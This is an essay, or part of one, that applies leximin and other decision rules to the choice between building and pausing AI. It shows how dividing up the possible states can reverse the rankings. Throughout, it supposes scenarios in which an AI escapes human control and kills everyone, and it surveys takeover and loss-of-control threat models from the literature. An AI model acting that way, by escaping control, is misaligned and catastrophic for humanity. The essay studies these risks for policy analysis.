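- Build: 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2
- Pause: 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2

The lists first differ in third place, where Pause has 1 and Build has 0, so Pause ranks higher. Deleting state 3 instead would put Build ahead, and deleting both would restore the tie. Deleting state 1, in which both options lead to extinction, would make no difference. Both options start with the same number of 0s, so the higher-ranked option is the one for which the chooser has ruled out more extinction states. If those numbers are equal, the ranking depends on the deletions at the next level.

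Karni and Vierø allow for such deletions by separating the conceivable states, which are all the functions, from the feasible ones, which the chooser considers possible. One of their examples shows how a deletion can go wrong. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the mosquitoes that carry yellow fever bred in the bowls. Nobody yet understood how the disease spread, and the doctors didn't consider it possible that the bowls were helping to spread it.

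The original Build/Pause table depends on similar deletions. With four outcomes there are 16 functions, and the table includes only three. In one of the omitted functions, building leads to a good future and pausing leads to extinction. Adding it makes Build's list 0, 1, 2, 2 and Pause's 0, 0, 2, 3, which puts Build ahead. This state seems entirely possible, so omitting it needs a justification. But it seems just as possible that building leads to extinction and pausing to a good future, and if we add that state too, Pause leads again.

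Deleting the impossible functions leaves one function for each cell of the coarsest partition for the available options, so the reversal caused by Inspect returns. The reversal first happened because Inspect had two possible outcomes in F but only one in each of U and N. If Inspect could have had any of the four outcomes in every state, each state would have split into four, and Pause would have stayed ahead of Build.

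### Equally probable states

New options cause no such trouble in Karni and Vierø's model, because the chooser assigns probabilities to states. When a new option divides a state, the probabilities of the parts add up to the probability of the original state.

A leximin user could get the same benefit by dividing the possibilities into equally probable states. In the earlier example, building carried a 40 per cent chance of extinction and pausing 2 per cent. If the example is divided into fifty states of 2 per cent each, extinction occurs in 20 of them under Build and in one under Pause. Leximin now ranks Pause above Build, reversing its earlier ranking.

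Counting extinction states now amounts to comparing probabilities of extinction, so we can state the rule in terms of probabilities. Cho (2012), in *Probabilistic Assignment*, does this for people who receive things like school places by lottery, using each person's ranking of the places to rank the lotteries. Under the version that corresponds to leximin, a person prefers the lottery with the lower probability of their worst place. If those probabilities are equal, they compare the probabilities of their next-worst place, and so on.

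This rule ranks every pair of lotteries and is transitive. Cho also notes that moving probability from a worse outcome to a better one always improves a lottery, so the rule satisfies strong dominance whenever every state has nonzero probability. Splitting F doesn't affect the ranking.

The drawback is that the chooser must have probabilities, and someone who has them may see little reason to use them in this way. Any difference in the chance of extinction, however small, outweighs everything else. If those chances are equal, even a small difference in the chance of the next-worst outcome decides the ranking. Suppose two options each carry a 10 per cent chance of extinction. The first also has a 1 per cent chance of a poor future and an 89 per cent chance of a very good one, while the second has a 90 per cent chance of a good one. The rule ranks the second higher because it carries no risk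 of a poor future.

Blume and colleagues describe a less extreme policy, which the economist John Chipman studied in connection with investment. It minimizes the probability of ruin and then, among options that tie, maximizes expected wealth. If we replace wealth with utility and use the earlier values of 90, 95 and 100 for the three kinds of survival, this policy selects the first option. A chooser whose main concern is extinction could reasonably prefer it.

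We might hope to find equally probable states without assuming probabilities at the start. Schwarz considers a proposal by the philosopher Roger White to give two possibilities equal probability if and only if the evidence is neutral between them. After we have seen a thousand black ravens, the evidence is not neutral between the next one being black and its being green, so the proposal avoids the absurd bet. We might divide the possibilities until the evidence is neutral between all the resulting states, and then count them.

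Schwarz thinks this could work but points out that the chooser would be adopting degrees of belief, and so would no longer be deciding under ignorance. The same is true if the chooser uses the states for leximin. Dividing U and F in this way also requires judging how strongly the evidence supports each, and a chooser who can do that already has much of the information that leximin was supposed not to need.

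### Weights on sets of states

A chooser may have some evidence but not enough to give each state a probability. Belief functions can represent such evidence by putting weights on sets of states without dividing a set's weight among its members.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends them to policymakers. Lohn imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The evidence that a roll will give a star has a weight of 1/6, and the evidence that it won't has a weight of 2/6. The remaining 3/6 is ignorance, because the unseen sides might or might not have stars.

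Given this evidence, an event's Belief is the total weight on sets in which the event is certain, and its Plausibility is the total weight on sets in which it is possible. For the star, Belief is 1/6 and Plausibility is 4/6. Denœux explains that, for a single body of evidence, these are the lowest and highest probabilities the event can have, however we divide each set's weight among the states in that set.

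Splitting a state doesn't change either number. Any weight on F becomes weight on the set containing F1 and F2, and nobody has to decide how much each should get. But the evidence doesn't always rank the options. Suppose two analysts assess the original three states:

| | Analyst 1 | Analyst 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on U alone | 30% | 20% |
| Weight on F alone | 10% | 10% |
| Weight on N alone | 0% | 10% |
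| Weight on "F or N" | 0% | 40% |
| Weight on "U, F or N" | 60% | 20% |
| Chance of extinction if we build | 30–90% | 20–40% |
| Chance of extinction if we pause | 10–70% | 10–70% |

For Analyst 1, Pause has both the lower minimum and the lower maximum. Denœux calls ranking options this way interval bound dominance. Pause ranks as safer whether the chooser is pessimistic or optimistic about the undivided weight. But this doesn't guarantee that Pause is safer. If all of the undivided 60 per cent belonged to F, the chance of extinction would be 70 per cent with Pause and 30 per cent with Build. In this table, Pause is safer however the weight is divided only if its maximum is below Build's minimum.

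Analyst 2 has more evidence that the chooser's AI would be controllable, and most of that evidence doesn't settle whether a pause would fail. A pessimist who looked at the maximums would favour Build, and an optimist who looked at the minimums would favour Pause. With no evidence, all the weight would be on "U, F or N". Both options would then have a range from 0 to 100 per cent, and the cautious version of the rule would be maximin, which ranks them equally.

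Philippe Smets proposed dividing each set's weight equally among its members when someone has to act, which always produces a ranking. For Analyst 1, this gives a 50 per cent chance of extinction with Build and 30 per cent with Pause. But if someone splits F into three, five states share the undivided 60 per cent, and the chances become 42 per cent with Build and 46 per cent with Pause. The ranking is therefore again sensitive to splitting. Denœux reports a proof by Nic Wilson that, over all possible splits, the method's results range between the lower and upper values that the undivided weights give.

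Combining evidence from several experts is also difficult. Lohn considers two independent experts who are 15 and 20 per cent certain of a catastrophe. Their remaining weight could represent ignorance or confidence that there will be no catastrophe. In the second case the experts partly contradict each other, and there are two well-known ways to handle the conflict. Dempster's rule rescales the weights on which they agree, while Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance. If the experts are assessing Build, and Pause has a known 10 per cent chance of extinction, the results are:

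| Remaining weight | Rule for combining | Chance of extinction if we build | Safer option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32–100% | Pause |
| Confidence in safety | Dempster's | 4.2% | Build |
| Confidence in safety | Yager's | 3–32% | Not settled |

Lohn acknowledges that such disagreements are an important shortcoming and that no rule for combining evidence is always best. His main aim is to improve how people describe risk. The brief reports that one group of forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25 per cent. That could mean strong evidence on both sides, weighted 25 per cent for and 75 per cent against, or it could mean 0.1 per cent for, 0.3 per cent against and 99.6 per cent ignorance. Knowing which they meant would help a chooser see how much the evidence can rank. To compare Build with Pause, though, the forecasters would have to assess each option separately,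 because a single figure for AI catastrophe doesn't show how much the risk depends on the choice.

### Agreeing on a partition in advance

Smets knew that splitting could change the results of his method, and required the chooser to pick a "betting frame", meaning a fixed list of states, before calculating anything. Denœux objects that it isn't always clear how to pick one. One answer is to let the people involved agree on the list before anyone scores the options.

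Agreeing on the list in advance prevents anyone from lengthening it after seeing which option is losing. *Framing Contingencies* (Ahn and Ergin, 2007) models people whose preferences depend on how the possibilities are described, because they give weight to the events that the description lists explicitly. Karni and Vierø point out that the parts of an event can together get more weight in this model than the whole event. Listing "a company causes extinction" and "a government causes extinction" separately could therefore make a failed pause seem more likely, even to people who use probabilities.

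The protection is weaker when people can predict the scores. Anyone who understands leximin can see that splitting F hurts Pause and splitting U hurts Build, so people may negotiate for the list that favors the option they prefer. Having the list drawn up by people who don't know which options are under consideration would help, but such people would be hard to find in a debate about AI.

A fixed list also makes it harder to assess new options. Suppose the parties have agreed on U, F and N when someone proposes Inspect. Its outcome in F is mixed, since it stops companies but not governments. If they cautiously score it as 0, Inspect's list is 0, 1, 1, which is worse than Build's 0, 1, 2 and Pause's 0, 2, 3. Pause stays ahead of Build, so the reversal doesn't happen. But Inspect gets no credit for preventing extinction in F1, even if nearly every dangerous rival is a company. The parties could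 correct this by reopening the list and splitting F, but Build would then move ahead of Pause.

Agreement also does not show that the list is correct. Even if each of the two committees described earlier had agreed on its table in good faith before scoring anything, they would still have reached opposite recommendations.

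## Extinction by our own AI and extinction caused by a rival

In state U, Build ends with the chooser's own AI killing everyone, and in state F, Pause ends with a rival doing so. The table scores both extinctions as 0. They may well be distinct outcomes under Broome's and Gustafsson's tests, but applying leximin requires knowing whether they are equally bad.

### Where the two extinctions overlap

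Extinction caused by a rival would probably also be extinction by AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn of three dangers in a race between the United States and China: a rival could overtake, the race could start a war, and people could lose control of AI far more intelligent than they are. The last danger exists whichever country builds the AI, and competition may increase it. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), some people who expect extinction argue that a race will encourage developers to cut corners on safety.

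Published lists of causes often include racing alongside loss of control and misuse. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) uses a well-known list of four: malicious use, an AI race, organisational failures and rogue AI. Kauk asked 241 language models which would be the most likely primary cause of human extinction or a similar loss of power. Rogue AI received 88 per cent of the answers and an AI race 10 per cent. But the models had to choose one cause, though they were told that the causes can interact. If a race led a rival to release an AI it couldn't control, two people could describe the same event differently, one blaming the race and the other the AI.

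Other lists divide the possibilities differently. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) classify scenarios by who intended to kill: nobody, a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself. They assign a scenario that fits several categories to the first that fits. An accident in the chooser's laboratory and one in a rival's would then both count as unintentional. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, instead classifies risks by whose actions lead to them, which could separate the two accidents. It acknowledges that many exhaustive taxonomies are possible.

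It can be unclear whether the chooser's AI or a rival's caused an extinction. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum 2025) argues that AI companies cannot yet stop a well-resourced state from stealing their models. Suppose the chooser builds an AI, and a rival steals it and loses control of it, and it kills everyone. How we classify this extinction doesn't matter if all extinctions score 0, but it could change leximin's ranking if one kind is even slightly worse than the other.

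### The case for treating them alike

Everyone dies in both cases. A person in Brazil who dies because of an American AI is no better or worse off than if a Chinese AI had been responsible. An impartial evaluator would care who built the AI only if that affected how people died or what came afterwards. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value as sentient, conscious and rational beings. Either extinction would destroy all of that value.

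A rival's motives probably don't make an extinction it causes worse either, because the rival would die too. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, makes a similar point in reply to people who say that China would go ahead if others stopped. He writes that Chinese leaders are unlikely to be more eager than American ones to destroy the world. An extinction caused by either country would therefore most likely be an accident.

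### Killing everyone and failing to prevent it

A chooser might still think it worse to kill everyone than to fail to stop someone else from doing so. Häggström compares AI developers to a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Unlike the driver, who asks the passengers first, developers have not asked the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

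A common defence of building the AI is that someone else would build it anyway. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Elon Musk has given this as a reason for taking part in the race. Häggström accepts that this thinking helps explain why companies continue, but denies that it excuses them. If he is right, a chooser has some reason to score own-AI extinction below rival-caused extinction. With those scores, leximin ranks Pause higher.

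One reply is that pausing is also a decision. A government that paused while knowing that a rival would kill everyone could hardly defend itself by saying that the AI wasn't its own. In a response to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne distinguish two senses of allowing an AI accident. In the broad sense, everyone allows accidents all the time, because nobody does everything possible to prevent them. The narrower sense, which they prefer, typically applies when someone is expected to give aid and knows they could have prevented the accident. Governments are expected to protect their citizens, but a chooser under ignorance doesn't know that a pause would fail, so a failed pause would probably not count as allowing extinction in the narrower sense.

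The chooser doesn't know that building would kill everyone either, but ignorance seems to excuse failing to prevent a disaster more readily than it excuses risking one. The taxi driver doesn't know that the car will crash, but is still wrong to take the risk without permission.

Permission could reduce this difference. Häggström notes that giving every individual a veto would stop almost any large project, and asks instead for democratic consent from a well-informed public. If such a public had voted to build, the chooser would have less reason to count extinction by its own AI as worse than extinction caused by a rival. The comparison would then depend on how the chooser reached the decision as well as on what happened.

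The line between doing harm and failing to prevent it is also less clear in a race. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) considers companies that might mistreat emulated human minds because they fear losing to competitors. If every company reasons this way, together they create the competition each fears. The same happens when each side builds AI because a rival might. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise argue that a country's own conduct affects whether its opponent races. A chooser who raced for years and then paused would share the blame if a rival it had provoked caused extinction.

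A more serious objection is that responsibility may not belong in the ranking of outcomes. Someone can think killing is worse than letting die without thinking that the victim of a killing has suffered a worse death. They could treat the wrongness of killing as a limit on what the chooser may do, and rule out any option that risks killing everyone without their consent. This would exclude Build before leximin is applied.

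If the chooser lowers the score of own-AI extinction instead, leximin gives responsibility far too much weight. In the earlier case where building is fatal in one state out of a thousand and pausing is fatal in the other 999, scoring own-AI extinction at −1 and rival-caused extinction at 0 makes leximin rank Pause higher. Few people who care about responsibility would accept 999 fatal states instead of one to avoid being responsible.

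### What survives afterwards

Some people think human extinction would be less bad if AI carried on in our place. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would really be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. A utilitarian argument for this view compares AI with an asteroid. An asteroid that destroyed all complex life would also destroy everything valuable that life might have achieved, whereas an AI that killed everyone might go on to build a civilization whose members could have lives as good as ours. Someone who cares equally about all sentient beings could not then regard extinction by AI as the loss of all future value, although it would still be a terrible disaster for the eight billion people who died.

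If this is right, an extinction that leaves flourishing successors should score higher than one that leaves nothing. Extinction caused by a rival could then be worse if, for example, the rival started a nuclear war before anyone had built an AI that could carry on without humans. But trying to build AI also risks war. Cappelen and colleagues mention that racing could lead the United States and China into nuclear conflict without either ever developing powerful AI.

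Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the hope that successors would make up for the loss. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say they care about the welfare of all minds, including artificial ones. But they think a superintelligence might not be conscious, and that even a conscious one would be unlikely to want a universe full of flourishing minds. The usual reply is that we know too little about future AI to assume its civilization would be worth less than ours. That uncertainty is a reason to suspend judgement, so it doesn't support scoring either extinction higher.

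Neither side of this dispute gives a reason to distinguish the chooser's AI from a rival's. If we don't know whether an AI would leave flourishing successors, we should treat that as part of the state. Let 0.5 stand for extinction with flourishing successors and 0 for extinction without them:

| | U, with successors | U, without | F, with successors | F, without | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
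| Pause | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |

From worst to best, Build's outcomes are 0, 0.5, 1, 1, 2 and Pause's are 0, 0.5, 2, 3, 3. Pause ranks higher, as it did in the original table.

The result is stranger if only the rival's AI could leave flourishing successors. U is then a single state, and the lists are 0, 1, 1, 2 for Build and 0, 0.5, 2, 3 for Pause, so Build ranks higher. Pause has fallen in the ranking even though part of what could follow a failed pause has become less bad, because F now takes up two places on Pause's list, and both are worse than everything on Build's list except extinction.

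In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) recognise that the value of successors affects how we classify extinction. They count extinction as an existential catastrophe because they assume it would also end humanity's prospects. They say that anyone who thinks successors could preserve those prospects must explain what would make the successors a continuation of humanity.

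### Extinction and lesser catastrophes

People often use "extinction" loosely for several kinds of catastrophe. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, distinguish four:

- Extinction: no humans remain.
- Near-extinction: the human population is drastically smaller for thousands of years.
- Loss of autonomy: AI becomes so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices or control their own destiny.
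- Loss of control: AI holds political power, but people may keep a good deal of freedom in their personal lives.

They say humanity fails to "survive" in the first three cases but not in the fourth. Scoring every failure to survive in this sense as 0 in a table would rank literal extinction and loss of autonomy as equally bad, which many people would reject.

The lesser catastrophes have no obvious ranking. Sienicki and Sienicki separate human survival, the capacity to sustain a civilization and meaningful human influence, and decline to place them on one scale of damage. A large, healthy population could permanently lose all influence over its future, while a disaster that killed most people could leave the survivors able to rebuild.

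Vredenburgh's *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* adds a future in which people survive with lasting low welfare. It also uses Kasirzadeh's distinction, from *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), between decisive catastrophes, which are abrupt, and accumulative ones, which build up through smaller disruptions. Cappelen and colleagues reply that speed and severity can vary independently. A sudden nuclear war might leave survivors barely able to feed themselves, while AI might gather power slowly and then kill everyone. They also doubt that AI in control of the world would keep people poor but alive, because competition for resources that reduced people to subsistence could also push them below it.

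These distinctions matter because a failed pause might not end in extinction. Many supporters of racing fear that an authoritarian rival would use AI to dominate the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a table of payoffs in which a country gets 0 if it holds back while its opponent races, and 1 if both race. They add in a note that extinction may be substantially worse than an opponent's dominance. If a race between both sides were likely enough to cause extinction, the payoff for racing against a racing opponent could fall below 0. It would then be better to hold back even if the opponent raced.

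The same change would help Pause in the present table. If a failed pause led to a rival's dominance, scored at 0.5, Pause's outcomes would be 0.5, 2, 3 and Build's would still be 0, 1, 2, so Pause would rank higher because its worst outcome would be better. But if the chooser's AI would take away people's autonomy while the rival's would kill them, Build would have the better worst outcome and rank higher. Someone who thought permanent oppression worse than extinction, and thought only a rival would impose it, would also favour Build. It is doubtful that only a rival would do so, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that any group that controlled sufficiently powerful AI could use it to dominate the world.

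This shows that domination, loss of autonomy and extinction need separate scores, but not that one extinction is worse than the other. Even with those scores in the table, each option will probably still have at least one state in which everyone dies. If so, their worst outcomes tie again, unless some other outcome is worse than extinction.

### The effect on Build and Pause

How the two extinctions compare determines whether the division of F matters:

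| Comparison of the extinctions | F as one state | F divided in two |
|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | Pause ranks higher | Build ranks higher |
| Own-AI extinction is worse | Pause ranks higher | Pause ranks higher |
| Rival-caused extinction is worse | Build ranks higher | Build ranks higher |
| Neither worse, nor equally bad | Neither ranks higher | Neither ranks higher |

In the second and third rows, the worst outcomes differ, so no further division of the states can change the result.

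The third row has the least support. Responsibility gives some reason to think extinction by our own AI is worse, although that reason may not belong in the ranking. The value of successors and the danger of lasting oppression could favour either option, depending on the facts. None of these arguments shows that everyone's death is worse simply because a rival caused it.

Two rivals who both adopted the third row would also endanger each other. If each faced a table like this one, leximin would rank Build higher for both if they thought extinction by the other's AI slightly worse than extinction by their own, and Pause higher for both if they thought the opposite. A tiny difference in how they scored extinction could therefore determine whether they raced.

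### When both options could end in extinction

A pause might fail in the same state in which the chooser's AI would escape control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that most of the catastrophic risks they discuss are already present when only the opponent races. Suppose the possibilities are a state E, in which everyone dies whatever the chooser does, together with U and N:

| | E: the chooser's AI would escape; a pause would also fail | U: the chooser's AI would escape; a pause would hold | N: neither danger is real |
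|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Pause | 0 | 3 | 2 |

Pause is as good as Build in E and N and better in U, so strong dominance requires preferring Pause. Leximin also ranks Pause higher, because Build's list is 0, 0, 2 and Pause's is 0, 2, 3.

If rival-caused extinction is scored at −1, Pause's outcomes become −1, 3, 2, and leximin ranks Build higher because its worst outcome is 0. Yet building kills everyone in two of the three states, pausing does so in one, and building saves nobody in any state. The ranking depends entirely on E, where the decision affects only whose AI kills everyone. It would stay the same even if U were divided into a thousand states, in all of which building is fatal and pausing is not, or if −1 were replaced with −0.0001.

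Strictly speaking, leximin has not violated strong dominance, because the new score makes Pause worse than Build in E. Maximin and the protective criterion also rank Build higher, since they too compare the worst outcomes first. The Laplace rule ranks Pause higher. With the earlier utilities of 95 for a good future and 100 for a very good one, Build averages about 32 and Pause about 65, and a one-point difference between the extinctions barely changes these averages.

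A leximin user could avoid this result by ranking outcomes in broad classes and putting every extinction in the same class. That seems reasonable if the user cares only slightly about who causes extinction. But the boundaries between classes would need some justification, and putting the two extinctions in one class restores the tie, so the ranking again depends on how F is divided.

### If nobody can rank the two extinctions

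A chooser might find the arguments about responsibility and successors too different to weigh against each other, and conclude that neither extinction is at least as bad as the other. Leximin then ranks neither Build nor Pause higher.

A chooser who can't rank the two kinds of extinction must still choose between Pause and Build. Kaivanto (2016) describes prospectism, the philosopher Caspar Hare's rule for choosing with incomplete preferences. Roughly, an option is permissible if it is best under at least one way of completing the ranking that respects the chooser's existing preferences. If we apply this rule to leximin, Pause is best under a completion that ranks own-AI extinction as worse, and Build is best under one that ranks rival-caused extinction as worse. Both options are therefore permissible in the original table, whether or not F is divided.

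This is very permissive, since it also allows the chooser to build in the table with E, where building saves nobody and kills everyone in an additional state. Refusing to rank the extinctions is therefore neither neutral nor especially cautious.

The chooser may be able to rule out some completions, though. Suppose they are sure that rival-caused extinction is no worse than own-AI extinction, but can't decide whether the two are equally bad. In the table with E, both remaining completions favour Pause, so building is no longer permissible. The same is true of the original table if F is one state. If F is divided in two, the completion that ranks the two extinctions as equally bad favours Build and the other favours Pause, so both options remain permissible.

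## Ways a pause could fail, counted as one state or several

If the two extinctions are equally bad, leximin's ranking of Build and Pause depends on whether "a pause would fail" counts as one state or several. The earlier tables split this state by a trivial detail, whether the rival was a company or a government. But people who argue about pausing AI describe failures that differ in more important ways.

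### Four ways a pause could end in extinction

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Most would not kill anyone directly. For example, a pause might come too early and make people less willing to pause later. But at least four could plausibly lead to extinction.

The case for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects advanced AI to cause human extinction by default. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its report *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* proposes an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI projects anywhere. Governments could start building it before they agreed whether to use it.

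The most familiar failure is that a rival state keeps developing AI. Cappelen and colleagues describe AI development as a race in which the winner would gain enormously while everyone bears the risk, so a country that stops still faces the danger its rivals create. Bostrom adds that an international agreement would tempt its members to cheat. MIRI argues that governments could enforce a pause by monitoring who has the specialised chips that advanced AI requires, because those chips come from a fragile supply chain. MIRI concedes that this would become much less promising if the supply chain expanded first.

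Some supporters of a pause also reply that if a rival carries on, there was never a real pause. But a chooser can only try to pause, and state F covers the cases in which trying would fail.

A pause could also hold in public while a covert or military project continued. Bostrom warns that an exemption for national security would move AI work from civilian to military projects, with less transparency and perhaps less competent safety work. MIRI says a moratorium would have to cover every dangerous AI activity, which would rule out such an exemption. Better algorithms make covert projects easier to hide by reducing the number of chips they need, so MIRI also wants to restrict the publication of such algorithms.

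The danger might instead come when the pause ends. If chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, lifting the pause could cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities, which Bostrom thinks would be riskier than steady progress. Supporters reply that a proper pause would also restrict work on chips and algorithms, and would last until people agreed it was safe to continue. A pause this strict would make a jump less likely, but it would be harder to negotiate and enforce.

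Finally, another catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, could strike during the delay. Bostrom argues that more advanced AI might have helped prevent it. Critics reply that an AI nobody knows how to control is more likely to add to the danger, and MIRI notes that people could still use narrow AI for biology and medicine during a moratorium. Leximin ignores probabilities, so the state belongs in the table as long as it is possible, even if the critics are right about the odds.

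Bostrom's main argument for building superintelligence is that about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure ageing. His simplest model assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If launching it carries a risk *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, meaning for any risk below about 97 per cent. In his later models, safety can improve over time, and waiting is often better. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, his formula gives a best delay of about nine years.

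Häggström (2026) objects in *Full speed ahead!* that this analysis leaves out future generations, people's actual preferences and their consent. Leximin gives the argument little weight for a different reason. Deaths from ageing make a future without superintelligence worse, but less bad than extinction, so they can affect the ranking only after the extinctions have cancelled out.

### Which of these failures are duplicates

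Pausing leads to extinction in all four cases, so any two of them are duplicates if Build has the same outcome in both. Suppose the chooser's AI would be controllable in each case. Building ahead of a hostile rival would still leave the world tense and diminished, as in the original table. Where no rival is involved, building might lead to a good future:

| How a pause would fail | Build | Pause |
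|---|---|---|
| A rival state would defect | 1 | 0 |
| A rival's covert project would continue | 1 | 0 |
| Progress would jump when the pause ended | 2 | 0 |
| Another catastrophe would strike during the delay | 2 | 0 |

With these scores, defection and a covert project are duplicates, and so are the jump in progress and the other catastrophe. But defection and the jump are not duplicates, because Build gives 1 in one case and 2 in the other.

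Merging the duplicates leaves two states in which only Pause is fatal. With U and N included, Build's list is 0, 1, 2, 2 and Pause's is 0, 0, 2, 3, so Build ranks higher. If Build gave 1 in all four cases where only Pause is fatal, those cases would merge into one state and Pause would rank higher.

If duplicate states are merged before leximin is applied, making an option's outcomes worse can raise its rank. If Build gave 2 in all four cases, they would form one state, and the lists would be 0, 2, 2 for Build and 0, 2, 3 for Pause, so Pause would rank higher. If Build's outcome then fell to 1 in the cases where a rival would defect or run a covert project, and nothing else changed, the four cases would no longer form one state. Pause's list would gain a second 0, and Build would rank higher.

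A pause could also fail if the government that announces it secretly exempts its own armed forces and their AI kills everyone. Pause would then lead to own-AI extinction. Some choosers think this is worse than rival-caused extinction. They ranked Pause higher under every division of the states when only Build could lead to own-AI extinction. If Pause can lead to it too, the worst outcomes tie again, and the ranking depends once more on how many states contain them.

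The test also depends on what kind of pause is on offer. Bostrom compares three:

- The leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions. This avoids many of the failures on his list, but it ends when a competitor catches up, and he thinks current leads are only a few months.
- A government imposes a moratorium. This can last longer, but it raises the risk of moving AI work into the military.
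- Countries agree on a prohibition. With good verification, this might prevent militarisation, but it is more likely to become permanent.

As with Inspect earlier, defection and a covert project could stop being duplicates if these are listed as separate options. This is because inspectors might find a covert project but be unable to stop a powerful state that refused to join.

### Splitting Build's failures just as finely

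There can be just as many ways in which building could end in extinction. MIRI groups AI catastrophes under loss of control, misuse, war and the lock-in of harmful conditions or values. Another possibility is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI takes over more of the economy and government. Vredenburgh compares risks that build up like this to financial crises, where banks become more fragile for years before a shock causes many of them to fail.

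These failures are not all duplicates either. A pause might give researchers time to solve the problem of control and lead to a very good future (3). It might do less about misuse, since terrorists could also misuse an AI that its developers could control. So suppose a pause leads only to a good future (2) in the state where building would end in fatal misuse. Adding this state to the table with two kinds of pause failure makes Build's list 0, 0, 1, 2, 2 and Pause's 0, 0, 2, 2, 3, so Pause now ranks higher.

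Under leximin, either side can therefore improve its option's ranking by listing more of the other option's failures. If each of Bostrom's fourteen items and each of MIRI's four kinds of catastrophe counted as a separate state ending in extinction, Pause would be fatal in fourteen states and Build in four, so Build would rank higher. Someone who favoured pausing could respond by dividing loss of control into more states, according to how the AI escaped and what it used to kill people.

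An even-handed analyst could use the same headings for both options, such as loss of control, misuse, war and gradual disempowerment, since each might cause extinction whether the chooser builds or a rival builds during a pause. Each option would then be fatal in four states. If Build leads to a poor future in each state where only Pause is fatal, leximin breaks the tie in favour of Pause, because Build has four 1s and Pause has none.

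This removes an obvious bias, but the equal counts come from the headings, not from evidence about the dangers. The dangers under different headings can also differ greatly in likelihood. A table with one state per cause would give the same weight to all four causes in Kauk's survey of language models, even though organisational failures received 1 per cent of the answers and malicious use a rounded 0 per cent, far behind rogue AI.

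### How the list of possibilities affects judgement

How possibilities are listed also influences people who use probabilities. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, report five studies in which people judged the chances of events that an analyst had listed. The judgements were biased towards giving every listed event the same probability. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start from equal probabilities and then adjust them too little to reflect what they believe.

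The wording of a question can suggest a list of possibilities. The question of how likely Sunday is to be hotter than every other day next week seems to have two possible answers, yes and no, which suggests a starting probability of 1/2. If someone instead asks how likely the week's hottest day is to be Sunday, there seem to be seven possibilities, one for each day, which suggests 1/7.

This could affect forecasts about a pause. Suppose someone believes a pause has a 20 per cent chance of failing, but gives an answer halfway between that belief and equal probabilities for every state listed. If the list is U, F and N, equal probabilities would give F 33 per cent, so the answer is about 27 per cent. If the four failures above replace F, equal probabilities would give them 67 per cent in total, so the answer rises to about 43 per cent.

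Fox and Clemen found that the bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, though leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. Their work follows earlier research on fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways a system could fail. One explanation for people's errors with these diagrams was that listed failures come to mind more easily than unlisted ones. Fox and Clemen conclude that no existing explanation, including this one, could fully account for their results.

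Markets do not necessarily correct the bias. The Journalist's Resource describes an experiment by Sonnemann, Camerer, Fox and Langer in which 192 people traded bets on financial, sports and weather events. The researchers divided the possible values of each event into four intervals, then merged the two lowest for one group of traders and the two highest for another. Traders who weighted their three intervals equally would give the low half of the range a probability of one third in the first group and two thirds in the second. The researchers found that market prices also depended on how they had divided the range.

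This suggests that asking forecasters for probabilities would not make the list harmless. But forecasters can at least use what they know to reduce its influence, which a leximin user cannot do.

### If lethal AI would be lethal whoever built it

Many supporters of a pause would reject state F, in which the chooser's AI would be controllable but a rival's would kill everyone. MIRI argues that nobody can reliably steer AI systems that surpass humans, and that even if the United States won the race to build one, the AI would end up in power. On this view, any AI that would kill everyone if a rival built it would also do so if the chooser built it.

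The table then needs a different set of states. In E, advanced AI would be lethal and a rival would build it during a pause. In U, it would be lethal but a pause would hold. In G, it would be controllable and a rival would use the pause to get ahead, which would leave the chooser's country with a poor future:

| | E: lethal AI; a pause would fail | U: lethal AI; a pause would hold | G: controllable AI; a rival would get ahead | N: neither danger is real |
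|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Pause | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Pause ranks higher under leximin, because its list is 0, 1, 2, 3 and Build's is 0, 0, 2, 2. Pause doesn't strongly dominate Build, because Build is better in G. But Pause ranks higher however the states are split, because it is fatal only in E, while Build is fatal in both E and U. The protective criterion also ranks Pause higher, because in the states where the options differ, Pause's worst outcome is 1 and Build's is 0.

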